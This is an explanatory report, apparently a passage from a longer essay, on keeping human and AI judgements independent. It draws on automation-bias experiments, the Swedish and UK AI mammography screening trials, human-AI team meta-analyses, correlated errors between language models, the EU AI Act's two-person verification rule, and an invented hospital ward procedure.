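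Better discipline only partly solves the problem, because pilots who watch carefully can still have the same training and see the same misleading displays. On Air France 447, for example, three pilots failed to recognise the stall. Requiring both pilots to check the airspeed will not help if the displays on both sides of the cockpit are wrong.

Even so, we can learn little from the student experiments about the strongest part of the case for a second pilot, because the right answer was always on the screen and the pairs never had to work out what an unfamiliar failure meant. Skitka tested whether two people watch a machine more closely than one, and Bahrami tested whether two people can combine their impressions of something uncertain. A crew facing a strange failure has to do both. If neither pilot looks beyond what the automation reports, they will not have two separate impressions to combine.

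The drive shaft failure in the NASA and FAA experiment came closer to testing diagnosis. Full crews used the critical checklist more often than lone pilots did, but this does not overturn Skitka's result, because the samples were tiny and the full crews also had more people to share the work.

### Advice that takes longer to check

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the same concern to people who supervise AI systems. They warn that automation bias can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control such a system. They argue from research and past failures, and do not test whether two supervisors do better than one.

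Skitka's students could check their aid by glancing at an accurate gauge. But checking an AI system's diagnosis or plan may mean repeating much of the work. That makes it more tempting to accept the advice, and both members of a pair face the same temptation. A second AI model may not help much if it tends to make the same errors as the first.

In Skitka's first experiment, the students followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions. As a rough illustration, if two people deciding separately each followed wrong advice that often, both would follow it about 42 percent of the time. In the other 58 percent, at least one of them would have a reason to object. If the second person goes along with the first, the pair will follow wrong advice 65 percent of the time without objection.

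## Breast screening: replacing one of two readers with AI

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists examine each *mammogram*, an X-ray image of the breast, and either can ask for a closer look. Radiologists call this *double reading*. It resembles having two pilots in a cockpit, except that many readers judge thousands of cases a year and researchers can later find out which judgements were wrong. Two Swedish trials, with more than 160,000 women in total, have tested replacing one of the radiologists with AI.

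### What the second radiologist adds

The two readings in double reading are not always independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains that some programmes let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others do not. In Stockholm, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, radiologists at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital judge each image without knowing their colleague's opinion, while second readers at Karolinska University Hospital can look at the first decision. A Karolinska reader who does so is in a similar position to a first officer who hears the captain's view before giving their own.

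If either reader sees something suspicious, two radiologists usually discuss the images and decide whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. British programmes call this step *arbitration*. Some centres arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others also review the cases that both readers want to recall.

A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, shows how much the second reader contributes. The first reader alone detected 63.7 percent of the cancers that came to light within two years, a share known as *sensitivity*. Double reading with arbitration raised sensitivity to 73.9 percent, while *specificity*, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, stayed at about 98 percent.

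The gain of ten percentage points is large, but much smaller than two independent readers would give. If the second reader was as good as the first, and arbitration never dismissed a correct suspicion, the correlation between the two readers' misses was about 0.56. Arbitration probably dismissed some, which would make the true correlation lower. Many shared misses are also unavoidable, because some cancers barely show on a mammogram or develop only after it is taken.

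Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30 percent.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The trial's name, MASAI, stands for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

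1. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with settings meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, which turned out to be 7.2 percent of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software's marks on suspicious spots stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading and switched the marks on.
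4. The software flagged about the top 1 percent as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.
5. As in standard reading, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them made a joint decision.

The two groups compared as follows:

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
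| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost no extra false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never spread. Finding more of these can lead to needless treatment, but Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the lowest-grade type, which is the least likely to become dangerous.

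The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Finding more harmless cancers would not reduce this number, so it is a better check on what the readers missed than the number of cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026), set out to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. They narrowly did so, as the rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without is well within what chance could produce, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer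 missed cancer cases".

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Gommers and colleagues' percentages match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. The AI group therefore had 65 more known cancers, although random assignment should have made the two groups nearly alike. Chance may explain part of this gap. The other extra cancers are probably ones that standard reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have caused harm. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the researchers plan to study the next screening round, which should help to separate early detection from unnecessary detection.

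MASAI removed the second radiologist from about 92 percent of examinations without any measurable harm. The second radiologist may still have been contributing, because AI was introduced at the same time and no group had one radiologist without AI. A Korean study compared one radiologist with and without AI, in a programme where only one radiologist reads each image. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the detection rate was 13.8 percent higher with AI support. The AI in MASAI therefore probably made up for some of what the second radiologist would have found.

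The trial also did not keep the two judgements separate. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk score, hoping for a "beneficial bias" that would make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This helps when the score is right, but when a cancer gets a low score, the only radiologist to see the image already has a reason to be less suspicious of it.

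Such cancers exist, and they tend to be the ones that radiologists miss too. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the scores, also on a ten-point scale, that an AI system gave to 1,254 known cancers. Only 26 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (about 3 percent) scored 7 or lower, compared with 109 of the 305 interval cancers (about 36 percent). The errors of the AI and the radiologists were therefore correlated, partly because some interval cancers were not yet visible to anyone. But the AI gave 40 percent of the interval cancers its top score, so it also picked out many images that two radiologists had passed as normal.

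### AI as an independent reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the other Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI system assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran. Each radiologist decided without seeing the other's decision or the AI's. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's results.

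The researchers had all three initial verdicts, so they could work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found. Two radiologists found 250, one radiologist with AI found 261, the AI alone found 246, and all three readers together found 269. The AI's maker, Lunit, reimbursed the hospital's costs, but the researchers state that the funders had no role in the study's design or analysis.

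The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and missed 23 that at least one radiologist had flagged. It did almost as well as two people while making partly different mistakes, as a good second judgement should. The trial cannot show how often all three missed the same cancer, because women whom none of them flagged had no further tests.

Replacing a radiologist with AI increased the number of flagged examinations by 21 percent, yet the number of recalls fell by 4 percent. The discussions removed the extra false alarms. Subtracting the trial's totals from one another shows what happened when only one of the three readers was suspicious:

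| Only reader to flag the examination | Flagged | Recalled after discussion | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Second radiologist | 1,030 | 160 (15.5%) | 8 (5%) |

The radiologists in the discussion were about three times as likely to recall a woman when only a colleague had flagged her as when only the AI had. Yet the recalls that began with the AI were about four times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. One explanation is that the radiologists dismissed the AI's weaker suggestions and acted only on the strongest. They may also have dismissed some real cancers. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists less likely to recall the woman.

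A later analysis of the same trial found a similar pattern when two readers agreed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussions led to a recall in 57.2 percent of the cases that both radiologists had flagged, but only 38.6 percent of those that one radiologist and the AI had flagged.

### Correct warnings that people overruled

To find out whether such dismissals do harm, researchers need to know which women later developed cancer. Warren and colleagues knew this because they used old mammograms from two London screening centres, with more than three years of follow-up. They compared the original two human readers with the first human reader paired with an AI system from Google, which employed some of the paper's authors. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases.

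After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well in 45,602 women. Before arbitration, the pair with AI had looked much better at spotting cancers early:

| Later cancers that readers flagged or recalled | Two humans | One human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening, before arbitration | 12.8% | 34.0% |
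| Cancers found at the next screening, after arbitration | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. It would be unfair to count all of these as human errors, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location. The arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 healthy women. About 96 percent of their decisions to overrule it were therefore right, which gave them good reason to doubt any particular warning.

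Still, the AI had detected signs of cancer that two people had missed, and most of that advantage disappeared when other people settled the disagreements. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of *algorithmic aversion*, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. That may have contributed, but the readers also had sensible reasons for doubt. They could compare earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, and the software marked suspicious areas without explaining why.

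The disagreements also took time to settle. Readings fell by 46 percent, but arbitrations rose by 22 percent at one centre and by 142 percent at the other, which had previously arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36 to 44 percent, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

### When the AI is wrong and the radiologist sees its answer first

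Radiologists can also trust a machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use the standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the experimenters had simulated the AI. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggested ratings were wrong.

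| Radiologists' experience | Errors when the suggestion was right | Errors when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderate | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Most | 17.7% | 54.5% |

Experience reduced automation bias, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

The radiologists did not gain much from the correct suggestions either. Copying every suggestion would have produced errors on 30 percent of the 40 images. The least experienced radiologists made errors on about 38 percent and the most experienced on about 29 percent. The least experienced would have done better by copying the AI every time, because they rejected too many of its correct suggestions. They also accepted too many of its wrong ones.

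The table compares different images, so part of the gap may exist because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to read. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of one set of scans as clear without AI, but only 23.3 percent when the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The rate fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent among moderately experienced readers and did not change among very experienced readers. There were apparently only three readers at each level, so the study is weak evidence that long experience gives complete protection.

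Radiologists in the Swedish trials did not follow the AI as readily as these experiments would suggest. In MASAI, they recalled only 38.9 percent of the women whom the software had flagged as extra-high risk, despite instructions to recall all but the obvious false alarms. But they received a risk score, which they still had to interpret, while Dratsch's volunteers received a specific rating that they could simply accept. Most high scores in screening turn out to be false alarms, so radiologists also get plenty of practice in rejecting them. The MASAI radiologists looked at the image before they saw the AI's marks, and those in ScreenTrustCAD made their first decision without any AI results.

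### How far the results apply to cockpits

Screening can produce good evidence because it involves so many similar cases, but cancers are rare enough that MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20 percent rise in interval cancers. The NASA and FAA experiment had six runs per condition for each failure. A trial comparable to MASAI is impossible for an AI second pilot in real emergencies, because events such as dual generator failures are too rare.

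Developers can also adjust screening software as results come in. Dembrower and colleagues set the AI's threshold using 6,625 old examinations, aiming to find 2 percent more cancers than two radiologists would. The actual gain was larger, and they concluded that hospitals might need to recalibrate the system repeatedly. An AI system for aircraft failures could learn from simulations, but only of failures someone had thought to simulate.

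Even in screening, small changes such as a different make of machine may matter. Only 0.9 percent of the images that Google used to train its system came from Siemens machines. On Siemens images, the pair with AI had a sensitivity 5.7 percentage points below that of the human pair, although this could be chance because there were only 35 cancers. The developers could exclude examinations that the software was not built for, such as those of women with breast implants, and leave them to two human readers, but nobody can exclude a compound failure like the one on Qantas 32 in advance.

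The human and the AI also have different information in screening. In MASAI, 169 women in the AI group were recalled because of symptoms they had reported, which are not part of an image score. The image is also usually reliable, whereas in a damaged aircraft an AI system might receive false readings from the same broken sensors that mislead the pilots.

Screening also allows more time than some aircraft emergencies. Radiologists can set a difficult mammogram aside for a colleague, and a mistaken recall causes worry and extra tests but rarely a disaster. The Air France 447 crew had only a few minutes, but the Qantas 32 crew had time to rerun their landing calculation, and a pilot choosing a diversion airport may have time to consult someone on the ground. Screening is a better guide to these less urgent decisions, and to routine cross-checks of altitudes and switch settings, which are frequent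 and easy to verify afterwards.

The most important difference is who settles a disagreement. Both Swedish trials kept two radiologists for the consensus discussions, so they provide no evidence that one person using a machine can safely settle a difficult case. A lone pilot who disagreed with an AI system would have to decide whether to trust the system or their own first impression, with no one else in the cockpit to ask.

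## Designing human-AI teams that keep judgements independent

When a person and an AI system disagree, the person usually makes the final decision. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the better of the two would do alone. Teams can improve on that average, though much depends on who judges first and how disagreements are resolved.

### When the team does worse than its better member

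*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare very different tasks, the paper expresses differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. People and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

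The shortfall varied with the task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | Combination compared with its better member |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They point to a study that used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The last three rows here are a rough calculation, which assumes that the errors of people and AI were unrelated and that people kept any answer they shared with the AI:

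| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where only one of the two was right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those cases that people settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Share needed to match the better member | 69% | 61% |

For the hotel reviews, either the person or the AI had the right answer about 88 percent of the time. People still did worse than the AI because they too often chose the wrong answer when the two disagreed.

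Comparing a team with its better member sets a demanding standard, because experimenters identify that member after seeing the results. A hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better, and nobody knows this in an unfamiliar failure. Average accuracy also counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

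Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read newer experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 420 papers, human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. Improvements over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Neither analysis can show that explanations caused the difference.

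Combinations also did better in the newer experiments when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that fixed such a split in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. Dividing the work can increase output, but it can also remove the second judgement. If the AI calculates the landing distance and the pilot chooses the airport, nobody has checked either answer. A team can divide routine work and still have two judges for the few decisions where a mistake would be disastrous.

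### Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's

The simplest way to keep a human judgement separate is to record it before the AI's answer appears. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. But in ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists judged first, and their mistakes were partly different from the AI's.

These studies do not prove that the order made the difference, because neither compared one order with the other. In MASAI, radiologists saw a risk score from the start and still found more cancers than standard reading did. But even if the order doesn't affect results, recording the human answer first lets a hospital or an airline find out whether its staff agree with the AI or merely copy it.

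The same order can reduce people's influence on each other's judgements. In the routine that Sarter and colleagues describe, the captain could ask for the first officer's assessment before giving their own. This would require no extra work and would make the first officer's answer more independent.

Writing an answer down can also make people defend it, and the ScreenTrustCAD radiologists were already reluctant to act on the AI's suspicions alone. A record of how often each judge has been right in similar disagreements would help more than a rule favouring the person or the machine. Recording confidence could also help, based on Bahrami's model, as long as the team knows how well each judge's confidence predicts being right.

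Urgent alarms are an exception. A stall warning has to sound immediately, whether or not the pilots have written anything down. The AI should hold back only a diagnosis or a recommendation, and only when there is time to wait.

### Information that can fail separately

A sealed answer gives little protection if both judges look at the same faulty reading, as the Qantas 32 pilots did. Kahn and colleagues describe a much larger failure of this kind at the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. A second official reading the same accounts would not have been an independent check, but comparing them with bank records might have been.

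Each judge therefore needs at least one source of information that the others' faults cannot affect. In a cockpit, this might be a look at the wing or a handling check. In breast screening, it might be the symptoms a woman reports, which are not in the image the AI analyses.

It is better to give every judge the essentials, plus something the others don't have, than to split the information completely, since a radiologist who sees only the symptoms will miss most cancers. It also helps for the team to pool what it knows after the first answers, because judges who report only their conclusions may never discover that one of them had the decisive fact.

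### An objector, a decider and a deadline

Teams sometimes appoint someone to challenge the plan. None of the experiments described so far tested this, but the indirect evidence suggests that a vague instruction will do little. Telling Skitka's students to check the automated aid made no significant difference, whereas expecting individual feedback made Cymek's participants check more.

The challenger should therefore have a specific job that leaves a record, such as naming one observation that would prove the current diagnosis wrong and then looking for it. A good challenge makes the right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The Qantas 32 crew, for example, questioned the instruction to switch off healthy pumps and still followed it.

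An objection also needs someone to rule on it in time. Air France 447 lacked a clear decider, and the crew at Portland never set a deadline. A team can avoid both problems by agreeing on these points beforehand:

- who decides if the judges still disagree
- when that person must decide
- what the team will do in the meantime

The interim action should be easy to reverse and should not make the situation much more dangerous if either diagnosis proves right. Holding near the airport gave the Qantas 32 crew time to think, but it would have been a dangerous default at Portland. The interim action therefore needs a time limit or a condition that ends it.

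The person who decides also needs new evidence if possible, because someone who has heard only the two conclusions may not do much better than chance.

### Keeping the second person ready

A second judge may be asleep, in another room or busy with other patients. They can't help immediately, partly because of sleep inertia if they have just woken, and partly because they don't know what has happened. Not knowing hampered returning captains both on Air France 447 and in the NASA and FAA experiment.

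Alerts alone do not solve this. Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and admitted that he drove past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The driver in the system's first fatal US crash, a few weeks later, had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

A better handover would give the second person a short log of what changed, what the team has done, and which steps it cannot undo. The second person should read this log and the main instruments before hearing anyone's explanation. This takes perhaps a minute longer than a spoken summary, but it leaves some chance that they will reach a different diagnosis. If there isn't time, the team has to tell them the most urgent fact first.

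### Cockpit teamwork with a machine

*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how NASA researchers would apply cockpit teamwork to automation. They start from a routine called *verbalize, verify, monitor*, in which a pilot states an intended action, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. An AI system could follow the same routine by displaying an intended route change, waiting for the pilot to confirm it, and then showing whether the aircraft is following the new route.

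They also propose *working agreements*, which set in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route by itself but alert the pilot and wait for approval if it detects a hazard. An agreement can also set how large a risk or saving must be before the system suggests a new plan, so that it doesn't interrupt the pilot every time the wind shifts.

Another of their ideas is a "course of action scratch pad". The pilot enters a plan, and the automation predicts its risks, fuel use and arrival time. This helps keep the pilot's judgement independent because the pilot has to think of a plan before the automation evaluates it. The pilot can also tell the system about things missing from its database, such as a hospital near an airport.

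The NASA researchers want the human and the machine to share an accurate picture of the situation, which they need to coordinate their actions. But sharing it too early can lead both to make the same mistake. They can keep their judgements independent and still coordinate if they first form separate views of what is wrong, then compare them, and only then begin stating and verifying each action. Shively and colleagues propose these methods without testing them. They also leave open how a system should get the attention of a pilot who isn't listening.

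EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists a person from *human-AI teaming*, which it divides into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps with the person's goal and follows a division of tasks that its designers fixed beforehand. In collaboration, the person and the system work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes. Collaboration could help with a failure that nobody planned for, but the person and the system must exchange much more information, which makes it harder to keep their judgements independent. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

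### Can a second AI replace a second person?

Using a second AI model to check the first costs little, and the second model doesn't tire, but the check works only if the two make different mistakes. Several recent tests suggest that language models, the systems behind chatbots, often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on large sets of multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, both got about 22 percent of one set wrong and chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of those questions. This pair was an extreme case, but more accurate models generally agreed more often when both were wrong.

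*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but this is weak evidence of what the group knew, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7 percent of them.

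*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six out of 46 difficult science questions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models all got wrong. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, they tended to give it with high confidence. The sample was small, and some of the overlap could be chance.

These percentages are easy to misread, because two models can nearly always agree when both are wrong and still rarely be wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often models are wrong together and how often they then agree. It divides the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get ten questions wrong out of 100, share four of these, and give the same wrong answer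 to three. They agree on 75 percent of their shared errors, but the broader measure gives 3 out of 16, or 19 percent, because only one model was wrong on 12 of those 16 questions.

Shared training data is a likely cause of the overlap. Developers train their models on much of the same text from the internet, so a mistake that many websites repeat can end up in all of them. Developers also use similar methods. They first train models to predict the next word, which favours a common misconception over a rare correction. They may then train one model on another's output or build a new model on an old one, and the errors carry over. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found 97 percent agreement on shared errors between a Meta model that handles images and a related language model.

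Some of the agreement may come from faulty test questions rather than training. If the answer key is wrong, several good models will give the same answer and be marked wrong. This might also help explain why accurate models agree more, since faulty or very difficult questions make up a larger share of the few they still miss.

A second AI can still be useful for checking things that have a definite answer, such as whether someone entered the right aircraft weight. It is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it uses other sensors or another method, such as a program that calculates landing distance from physics instead of a second language model. These tests show that two models coming from different companies is poor evidence that they are independent. They cannot show whether pairs of models share more errors than pairs of people, because they don't compare the two. Before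 replacing a person with a second AI, an operator should measure how often both systems fail on the same realistic cases.

### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second human judgement for only one narrow use of AI, remote biometric identification. Users of these systems may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording.

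Such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as faces or voices with a database. The European Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that uses AI to find public figures in its archives. According to the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the rule does not cover systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photo would fall outside it.

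The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A separate restriction applies when police use a system to identify someone after the event. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes a ban on police decisions that harm a person's legal position and rely solely on the system's output.

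*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the two-person rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rule will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The rule may produce less independence than the word "separately" suggests. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the Act, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and accepts an automatic log of both confirmations as sufficient. Article 14(5) does not expressly stop the second person from seeing the first one's answer. Both people also start from a match the AI has proposed, and a false match is likely to be someone who looks similar. A stronger check would show each person several similar faces without marking the AI's choice.

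For all the high-risk systems it covers, Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to override the output, stop the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that awareness alone will not be enough, since even her fullest training did not reduce omission errors.

### Two people and an AI on a hospital ward

Suppose that a nurse, a doctor and an AI system have to judge whether a patient on an ordinary ward needs intensive care. The review begins when the patient's vital signs cross a set limit. If the patient is collapsing, staff skip the procedure and call the emergency team. Otherwise it runs like this:

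1. The nurse examines the patient. The doctor reads the history and test results. The AI analyses the trend in the vital signs.
2. Within five minutes, the nurse and the doctor each record "transfer" or "stay", with a reason. Neither can see the other's answer or the AI's.
3. The screen shows all three answers together, along with the readings that the AI used.
4. If all three agree, the nurse repeats one important measurement by hand, and the team acts unless the result is a surprise.
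5. If they differ, the patient immediately goes onto continuous monitoring. The person with the minority view speaks first, or the doctor explains the AI's readings if the AI is in the minority. The team then looks for one new fact that could settle the matter.
6. If they still disagree 15 minutes after the first answers, the senior intensive care doctor decides. If nobody can reach that doctor, the patient is transferred.

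Continuous monitoring is a reasonable interim action because staff can easily stop it and it helps whichever answer is right. It would not be enough for a patient who needs treatment within minutes, so the procedure has a deadline.

After 1,000 such reviews, a panel decides from the records which patients needed intensive care, without knowing who gave which answer. In this invented example, the nurse, the doctor and the AI were each wrong 100 times in their first answers:

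| Measure | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate: all three first answers wrong | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Rate of disagreement: the three answers differed | 180 of 1,000 | 18% |
| Correct overrides: the team rejected the AI's answer and was right | 60 of 90 | 67% |

If the errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong together only once in 1,000 cases. The actual rate is 20 times as high, so the hospital should look for a cause, such as a faulty sensor or a type of patient that all three misjudge. Nobody disagreed in those cases, so more discussion would not help, and the hospital can find them only if the panel also reviews cases where the answers matched.

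A fall in disagreement from 18 percent to 5 percent could mean that everyone had improved, or that staff had found a way to see the AI's answer first. The joint error rate helps to tell these apart, because if people are copying the AI, more of its errors will become errors by all three.

The AI was wrong in 80 of the 180 disagreements. The team corrected 60 of those errors, let 20 stand, and wrongly rejected the AI's answer 30 times. Including the 20 cases that everyone got wrong, the team made 70 mistakes, compared with 100 for any one judge and 80 for a simple majority vote.

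The share of correct overrides is misleading by itself. A team that overrode the AI only 20 times, and was right every time, would score 100 percent but leave 60 of the AI's errors uncorrected and make 80 mistakes in total. The hospital therefore also has to count the errors that people failed to override. It should separate missed transfers from unnecessary ones, because they do different amounts of harm.

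DLA Piper, a law firm, similarly advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the model itself. However, the records are only as reliable as the panel's verdicts, and it may be impossible to tell whether a patient who recovered in intensive care would have recovered on the ward.

### Time, staff, false alarms and blame

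The example also gives a rough idea of the extra staff time needed. If the second person spends five minutes on each of 1,000 reviews, that adds about 83 hours of work. If two people then spend 15 minutes on each of the 180 disagreements, that adds another 90. The team makes 30 fewer mistakes than one person alone, so avoiding each mistake takes almost six hours of staff time, not counting the senior doctor's. That may be reasonable for intensive care decisions but excessive for routine ones. At night, the ward may not have a second person to spare.

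Independence also increases false alarms if any judge can trigger a response. Suppose each of the three wrongly recommends a transfer for 5 percent of patients who don't need one. If they always make the same errors, 5 percent of those patients get an unnecessary response, compared with about 14 percent if their errors are unrelated. Each of these patients takes up a monitored bed that another patient may need. Too many false alarms can also lead staff to ignore later alarms.

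Hospitals and airlines can save effort by asking for a second human judgement only when a decision is dangerous and hard to reverse. MASAI did something similar by assigning two radiologists only to the examinations with the highest risk scores. But if an AI chooses which cases get a second look, no second person will check the ones it wrongly rates as low risk. Having a second person check a random sample of the remaining cases would show how often this happens.

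Shared decisions can also leave nobody feeling responsible, which encourages the kind of shirking that Cymek and colleagues found. Giving each check and each final decision a named owner should reduce this, but it can make doctors expect more blame for wrongly overruling the AI than for wrongly following it. If managers use the log mainly to find someone to punish, doctors will have good reason to go along with the AI.
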